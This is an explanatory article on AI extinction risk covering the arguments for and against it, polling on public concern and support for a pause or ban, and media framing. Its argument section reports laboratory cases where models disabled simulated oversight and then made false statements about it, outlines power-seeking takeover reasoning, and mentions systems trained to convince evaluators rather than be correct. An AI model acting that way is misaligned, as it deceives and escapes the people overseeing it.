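# Public opinion, media framing and calls to action on AI existential risk

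## What the extinction warning says and how it reaches the public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanently and severely deprive humanity of control over its future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern early in the history of computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes its revival to recent improvements in what AI systems can do. It remained largely a specialists' subject until 2023, when company heads and well-known scientists signed public letters about it. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

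Most people encounter the extinction warning, the claim that advanced AI could kill all or most of humanity, in a headline or a short clip. The reasoning behind it and the grounds for doubting it take longer to explain.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

"Frontier AI" usually refers to the most capable current general-purpose models and the companies that build them. The warning mostly concerns systems that may come next. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would perform most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest a gap as wide as the one between people and frogs. Polls and bills define superintelligence differently, which makes them hard to compare.

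The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI systems help with AI research, which produces systems that are better at research. The same loop improves chips and attracts the money to buy more of them. Researchers call a fast version of this loop an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers.

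The argument depends on problems with alignment as well as on speed. Alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Developers train models instead of programming them line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a trained model will do. Sometimes they reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators, but no better at giving correct answers. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead.

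In a weak system such errors are a nuisance. What would make them dangerous in a strong one is instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal, so that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known version of the full argument on this idea. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

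1. People will be able to build, at an affordable price, powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
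6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each of the six steps conditional on the ones before it, so the overall probability is the product of the six probabilities. Someone who gives every step an 80 per cent chance gets about 26 per cent, while someone who gives every step 50 per cent gets less than 2 per cent. Moderate disagreements at each step can therefore lead to very different estimates. Some writers reject this sequential structure. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites work that treats catastrophe as the end of many separate paths, any one of which would be enough. In that structure, adding paths raises the estimate, and five independent paths at 5 per cent each give about 23 per cent.

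The argument doesn't require AI to be malicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make the case bluntly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to be more powerful than people in the way that people are more powerful than chimpanzees. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) points out that humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without meaning to.

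People could also cause a disaster through how they use AI. Axios lists people using it to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively ceding it, whereas Bengio and colleagues discuss only the active kind. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity could have any of these scenarios in mind.

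### Why others doubt it

Thorstad accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. He says money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems that care so little about anything besides their goals that they would accept disempowering all of humanity to achieve them. Thorstad finds no good reason to expect training to produce such systems. The standard examples of misplaced goals come from very simple agents, and language models have a fair grasp of human morality. He told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds.

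That exchange is weak evidence, because a model's answer in a chat may not match what it does when it acts on a task. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory cases in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Still, misbehavior in a laboratory falls far short of showing that a model would trade away humanity, and Thorstad's demand for an argument linking the two is fair.

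Some sceptics doubt that machines want anything. Boudry's answer in *What Does AI Want?* is "nothing much". The mathematician Tim Gowers argued similarly in a conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, saying that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) classes his earlier objections as "layer-1" arguments, which occur to everyone at the start and have well-known rejoinders that have rejoinders themselves. He remains undecided. A common reply to the objection about wants is that behaviour is what matters. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define the dangerous capabilities by their observable outputs and effects and assume nothing about consciousness.

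Some also doubt that AI will change the world quickly. Even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much, and shortages of computing power could slow AI's self-improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that, like electricity, will take decades to spread. Morris (2026), in *VET*, an analysis of public talk about AI, thinks recent evidence goes against them, citing AI's new results in mathematics and its discovery of serious security flaws in common software. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but by September Axios was describing breathtaking leaps in autonomy and cyber capability over the past year. Such advances weaken any objection based on what AI cannot yet do, but they have much less bearing on Thorstad's objection,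 which is about what a capable system would be inclined to do.

Other critics consider the warning a poor use of public attention. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Others want more attention paid to the damage AI already does through bias, fraud, job loss or harm to children. On the television interview programme *Amanpour and Company*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the industry's own alarming messages misleading and named the habit "doom trolling".

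*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises and find where opposing chains conflict. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root conflicts were over causes, 26 per cent over forecasts, 19 per cent over present facts and 11 per cent over values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientists on opposite sides of the debate, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure leaves no second chance to develop them. The guests of one podcast are an odd sample of experts, but Koçak and colleagues point to a months-long exchange between opposing experts that located the disagreement in the same place. If they are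 right, laypeople cannot settle the question by checking present facts, and their views depend heavily on whom they hear and trust.

### Probabilities and remedies

Specialists express their views as p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. These figures circulate widely but do not all measure the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios; Morris notes that Hinton has also said 50 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something short of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky's estimate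 is close to 100 per cent.

None of these estimates is a measured frequency like an engine's failure rate. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. Outsiders hear it as they would a safety engineer saying that a plane has a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Both readings have some merit, since a person can be deeply unsure and still regard one in ten as an intolerable risk.

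Those who accept the warning mostly ask for a pause or a ban. A pause would temporarily halt the training or release of more capable models, while a ban, such as the one on superintelligence that US senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would have no fixed end. Someone can favour a pause but oppose a ban, so support for a pause in a poll is poor evidence of support for a ban.

### Framing, salience and agenda-setting

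Framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent. In the standard account, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though many frames do only some of these. News stories can frame the same figure, Hubinger's 10 per cent, in different ways. One story can present it as a safety alarm, with reckless companies as the cause and a ban as the remedy. Another can present it as fear marketing by a company that is about to sell shares, in which case the sensible response is disbelief.

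In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent chose the first. When the psychologists described the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22 per cent chose the first. Entman cautions that readers bring their own beliefs to a text, so a frame may have no influence on what they think. Researchers who count frames in newspapers can easily forget this.

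Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to its audience. In opinion research, the word usually means how high an issue ranks among the things people consider important. Salience in this second sense differs from worry, because someone may tell an interviewer that AI extinction is very worrying and then leave it off a list of the country's main problems.

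Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on that ranking. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw first tested the idea empirically in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, and asked them to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied nearly all the town's political news. The correlation between the emphasis on each issue in major news items and the emphasis voters gave it was 0.967.

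A correlation that high invites suspicion, partly because it appears to rest on very few points: the study's tables name only five substantive issues. It also compares the town as a whole with the media as a whole, without following individuals. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove their hypothesis, but thought media influence was the most likely explanation because few voters could observe national politics for themselves. That reasoning is weaker for AI in 2026, when vast numbers of people use chatbots and a researcher can post a warning directly to millions of readers. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research* how later research expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing.

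### The chain from warning to law

In the simplest account of how a warning might change policy, someone issues it and news media select and frame it. Members of the public then form beliefs, a few of those beliefs become priorities, and some of the people who hold them act. Officials notice, and a law may follow.

Researchers supply most of the warnings and much of the scepticism. AI companies build the systems, and several of their leaders have publicly given high estimates of the danger. Campaign groups such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute write statements and gather signatures, while journalists choose which claims to report and under what headline. Pollsters decide what to ask the public and how to word the questions. Lawmakers hold hearings and draft bills, which opponents of regulation try to stop or weaken. In the United States, the Trump administration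 has sided with these opponents, promising to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race with China.

The process of informing the public can fail at any stage. Most warnings never become news, and those that do are not a representative sample. Morris observes that traditional and social media tend to amplify extreme and negative accounts, which leaves less room for the view that AI is an ordinary technology. People who hear a warning may not believe it, or may believe it for a poor reason. In an availability cascade, for example, a claim gains credibility through repetition, whether or not it is true.

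People who believe the warning may still worry more about other things. Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction entered mainstream conversation. Even people who worry most about extinction may see nothing useful to do about it.

Action and official attention also do not always occur together. Policy attention is the time and notice that officials give an issue. It shows up in speeches, hearings and bills, most of which do not change the law. It can also arise without public pressure, because researchers and companies speak to lawmakers directly. Sometimes it comes before public awareness, as when a senator's proposal becomes the news story through which people first hear the warning.

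Opponents of regulation can argue that if the country that builds AGI first could dominate the others, a government that slows its own companies may hand that position to a rival. A lawmaker who fears that other countries would not stop can therefore accept the extinction warning in full and still vote against a pause. Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that a race would weaken safety practices and could end with neither country in control.

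## What polls find when they ask about AI and extinction

In polls taken between May and September 2026, 27 per cent of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity, and 73 per cent were concerned about the threat to human survival. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions, the answer options and the people who took part, though opinion may also have changed during those months.

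### The questions behind the headline figures

The 63 per cent comes from an online poll that the London firm Public First ran for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September, while warnings from Anthropic staff were in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of the 2,064 US adults considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent described the risk as significant and 26 per cent as moderate. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives matching figures and adds that 15 per cent saw a small risk and 7 per cent none, which leaves 15 per cent without an answer.

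An editor could write several headlines from this scale, because 37 per cent of respondents rated the risk "significant" or higher and 78 per cent saw at least a small risk. People may also mean different things by "moderate", with one using it for a chance of one in three and another for one in a hundred. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went beyond what the scale can show, because it measured how large people thought the risk was, not how frightened they were.

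Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The statement is easy to be concerned about because "could potentially" requires only a possibility. Answers about concern also mix how likely people think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be, so someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may still be very concerned.

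*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The poll asked about likelihood rather than concern, but that may not explain much of the gap. When YouGov asked one sample both questions in April 2023, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race and 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. Another difference is that The Argument's voters answered in late May and early June, before the September warnings.

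In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, a broader danger that includes disasters far smaller than extinction. The least leading question is in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks. The survey asks people to list three possible causes of human extinction and counts how many mention AI.

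| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026; 300 adults from an online panel | Three events that could cause extinction within 100 years, in the respondent's own words | 34% name AI |
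| Politico, reported by The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults, online | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

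### Naming AI and waiting for people to name it

Most of these questions are prompted, meaning the pollster brings up AI and the respondent reacts. Two surveys from the same panel in the summer of 2025 show how much the format can change the answer. In late June, 43 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2025) that they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In mid-August, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed eleven possible causes of extinction and let people choose up to three. Only 16 per cent picked robots or AI, behind nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). The two results are compatible, because a person can worry about AI and still think nuclear war more likely to cause extinction, but they give very different pictures of American opinion when quoted alone.

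Naming a danger can also create some of the concern. In April 2023, YouGov asked people about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43 per cent were concerned. Later in the interview, 66 per cent of the same sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. These answers are inconsistent, because nuclear extinction is one way for the human race to end. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the broader category that contains it. The 46 per cent for AI in the same poll was also slightly above the general figure.

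Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. In its first poll on AI and extinction, YouGov mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before it brought up extinction, as critics pointed out. For a second poll a few days later, YouGov removed that lead-in, placed AI among eight other threats and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 per cent did. The share who were concerned stayed at 46 per cent. Prompted concern therefore looks fairly robust to question order, even if asking about extinction itself raises concern.

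An unprompted question avoids that problem. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to name, in order of probability, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in August 2026.

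With 300 people in each survey, chance alone moves such figures by several points. For a random sample of n people, the 95 per cent margin of error for a share p is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a margin of 5.4 percentage points for the 34 per cent and 4.8 points for the 24 per cent before it. The margin for the change between them is √(5.4² + 4.8²), or 7.2 points. The rise of 10 points is larger than that, and if nothing had changed, a gap this wide would appear less than once in a hundred pairs of surveys. The rise from 12 to 15 per cent could easily be due to chance.

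The Observatory also says that the rise is accelerating, though it calls this conclusion "somewhat more speculative". Its figure grew by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The difference of 0.8 points has a margin of error of about 1.1, so a steady rise could have produced the same numbers. The Observatory does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself, partly because some participants gave careless or contradictory answers.

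The series' term for what it measures, "awareness", is also a little misleading. Someone who has read all about the extinction warning but rejects it would not list AI, and neither would someone who considers AI the fourth most likely cause of extinction. The series is better evidence of how readily Americans think of AI when they imagine the end of humanity.

### Who answers the questions

These margins assume a random sample, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money. YouGov's panels are also opt-in. If people who join such panels follow technology more closely than the general public, they will name AI more often, and a larger sample won't correct the bias. Comparisons over time suffer less, because a constant bias cancels out when one result is subtracted from another. But if Prolific's membership had shifted towards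 people who work with AI, part of the ten-point rise would reflect that shift rather than a change in public opinion.

In a probability sample, chance decides who receives an invitation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel chosen this way twice in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its report, gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for the 1,320 people in the second survey. Public First gives 2.2 points for its 2,064 people. Sample size explains only part of the difference. Public First's margin is what the standard formula gives for a perfect random sample, while Annenberg's is nearly 30 per cent wider than the formula gives because it allows for weighting.

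Weighting means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. It adds uncertainty, and it cannot correct for traits nobody measured, such as an interest in technology. An allowance for this uncertainty as large as Annenberg's would widen the margin of error for the Observatory's last rise from 7.2 to about 9.3 points. The rise would still slightly exceed that margin.

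### Whether concern has grown

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI often enough to show a trend. The best repeated question on extinction is YouGov's. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility of AI ending the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov (2023) found 18 and 25 per cent. The combined share fell to 36 per cent in a late 2024 survey, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov then recorded an increase during 2025.

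| Date | Concerned when asked about AI ending the human race | Name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| April 2024 | – | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 24% |
| August 2026 | – | 34% |

The two columns show different trends. About as many people expressed concern in mid-2025 as in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and an open letter had just called for a pause, but by the end of 2025 twice as many named AI without a prompt. Perhaps the idea became more familiar to people who would always have called it concerning if asked. The samples differ, so that explanation is tentative, but the comparison is a good reason not to read the Observatory's curve as a measure of growing fear.

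The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent.

Broader attitudes to AI moved less during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed people in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 of them took part both times. It did not ask about extinction. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years fell from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who said that government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent. Both changes are within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and the increase was just as large when Annenberg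 compared each person's two answers.

These interviews ended before September's warnings, but Quinnipiac University (2026) asked one question both before and after them. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 per cent in April 2025. At the end of September, after weeks of news about extinction, the figure was 53 per cent. People's expectations for their own daily lives therefore changed little, though the warnings may have affected their beliefs about humanity's survival.

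### Support for rules, a pause and a ban

Americans favour safety rules for AI by large majorities in nearly every format. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults in that poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right speed and 8 per cent too slowly.

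Support for stopping is smaller and depends more on what other options a poll offers. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for its benefits. The Express Tribune reports that 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it. Because Politico offered only two options, many people who wanted something in between may have chosen the pause.

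The clearest demonstration comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June and had them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
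| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Campaigners could truthfully cite the institute's polling to say that voters back a ban by 63 to 17, and lobbyists could cite it to say that they reject one by 66 to 21. The institute interprets the 63 per cent as rejecting an unregulated industry more than asking for prohibition. That seems right, especially as its "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people would find attractive. The "ban" would also have lasted only until research proved the stronger systems safe, so most people in the debate would call it a pause.

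Agree-or-disagree questions can inflate support because people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, often because that takes less effort than thinking of an objection. This tendency is called agreement bias, and the same institute's data are consistent with it. Between 82 and 86 per cent of people agreed with each of its three agree-or-disagree statements, including 82 per cent who agreed that AI smarter than humans should not be built until companies can show that they control it. When the institute asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, between 59 and 71 per cent were in favour. The proposals differed in content, so the format cannot explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough to make the higher figures suspect.

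*2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), by Demand Progress, another campaign group, shows the problem more plainly. It asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years and gave examples such as building nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Sixty-three per cent said yes and 17 per cent said no, which is a surprisingly large share given those examples. But people do reject statements they dislike. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2 per cent disagreed with the statement that humanity should not have the power to create it.

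In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published one of the most favourable poll results for a pause. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of 2,000 adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same share said that developers should not build superhuman AI until then, or should never build it, and 73 per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The communications firm Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, and they read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering (full report, Future of Life Institute, 2025). The descriptions meant that people did not have to guess what the terms meant, but the results reflect the views of people who had just read explanations from a group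 that wants a particular outcome.

A year later the same firm surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show a change since 2025. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026), published on 10 September, reports 68 per cent support for a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that proposes both a pause and a ban on superintelligence. That figure does not show whether voters liked the pause, the ban, or the idea of doing something.

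Polls sponsored by campaigners show much more support for a pause than the 48 per cent in Politico's poll or the 30 per cent who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's. But the sponsor is an imperfect guide to a poll's results. Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue, found support for safety standards as high as any campaigner has reported, and one campaigner, the AI Policy Institute, published the figure of 21 per cent for a ban. Knowing which options respondents were given is more useful for interpreting a figure than knowing who paid for the poll.

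How a pause is described may affect support for it less than its critics assume. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57 per cent with a bare version, 61 per cent with one that cited the fears of more than 1,000 technology leaders, and 60 per cent with one that also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, but with roughly 330 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of about five points. YouGov's first poll, taken soon after the leaders' open letter, had found 69 per cent support with the wording that cited their fears.

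Mentioning foreign competition appears to influence answers more. Politico's poll also asked whether people would let the United States fall behind other countries in AI if safer systems required it. Sputnik reports that 43 per cent would accept this and 37 per cent would take the risk to lead. The cautious side led by 6 points, compared with 17 on the pause, but the two questions differ in other ways, so the difference cannot be attributed to rivalry alone. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults consider competing with China highly important, while eight in ten say so about human control.

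Results on China also need care because respondents may have understood the question differently. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, only 5 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", and 43 per cent expected a negative one. Some of those expecting a negative effect may have meant that America would lose, and others that the rivalry would grow more dangerous. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the centre's announcement of the survey, described the item as being about "U.S.-China relations", which is a different subject. Thirty per cent of respondents were not sure, the largest such share for any of the thirteen areas the survey covered.

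### Differences by party, age and sex

All the polls so far surveyed Americans, so they are no guide to opinion in countries with different politics and no frontier AI companies. Within the United States, an October 2025 study by the research group Clearer Thinking found that people's characteristics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in concern about AI, and that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

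Until recently, Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on AI. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. A year later, the AI Policy Institute found that the parties differed by no more than six points on its main safety questions.

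By September 2026, when President Trump was publicly dismissing the danger, polls showed a political divide. Liberals and conservatives were split over extinction, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29 per cent of Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70 per cent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, but so did 60 per cent of Trump voters. The pause had the support of 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters, the latter matching the share of conservatives who told YouGov they were concerned.

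The size of the party gap also depends on the question. In mid-2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is far wider than the one the AI Policy Institute found, probably because answers also reflect views of a Republican administration. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, where people could choose only three causes of extinction, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI. But 56 per cent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for AI.

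Younger adults worry more about extinction. In April 2023, 60 per cent of people under 30 told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. Recent polls conflict on which age group is more negative about AI in general. In the mid-2026 Annenberg survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 per cent of the oldest group. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. But in the month Annenberg's second survey began, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 73 per cent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 34.

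Random error cannot explain a contradiction that large. The institute polled only likely voters and made them weigh concern against excitement, which may explain some of the difference. Annenberg's probability sample deserves more trust on this point, and Gallup's result agrees with it.

Women are more wary of AI in general than men are. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men were more concerned than excited. But when YouGov asked for the most likely causes of extinction, 17 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men chose AI.

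## How news media and popular culture present the risk

Until at least late 2024, news coverage of AI's harms dealt far more with jobs, deception and discrimination than with extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 news articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI. Only 7.24 per cent mentioned an existential risk. This figure is only approximate, for reasons that apply to much of the research on AI news.

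### How researchers measure coverage

Content analysis turns a large body of text into counts. Researchers choose outlets, dates and search terms, then remove irrelevant results. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched for "AI" and had to filter out stories about Air India. Researchers then define categories, called codes, and people or software assign the codes that fit each article. Researchers also check whether different coders assign the same codes.

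Two coders who agree on 75 per cent of cases have done less well than it sounds, because guessing also produces some agreement. A measure called Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With three equally common codes, coders who guess at random disagree two-thirds of the time, so 75 per cent agreement gives an alpha of only about 0.63.

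When software does the coding, researchers compare its decisions with people's. Recall is the share of the true cases that the software finds. Precision is the share of its finds that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the 27-country study, two people coded 1,060 short summaries of harms with excellent agreement (alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o then coded the rest of the 47,731 summaries, but its average F1 score against the human coders was a weak 0.60. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories with a recall of at least 0.70, including existential risk. Precision in some of these was only in the low to mid 0.60s. With a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.62, the model would flag about 13 per cent more cases than exist. The 7 per cent figure is accurate enough to show that existential risk was a minor theme,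 but differences of a point or two between countries mean little.

### AI news before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the semantic frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, taken from 5,846 articles on 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. A semantic frame is a typical situation with roles to fill. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes a frame in which the artists are the speaker. A semantic frame is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense, since one word can evoke it whether or not the journalist agrees with the warning.

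The number of articles rose about sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. Part of the increase may have arisen because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. That problem would affect changes in the articles' content less. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and the "warning" frame became three times as common relative to other frames.

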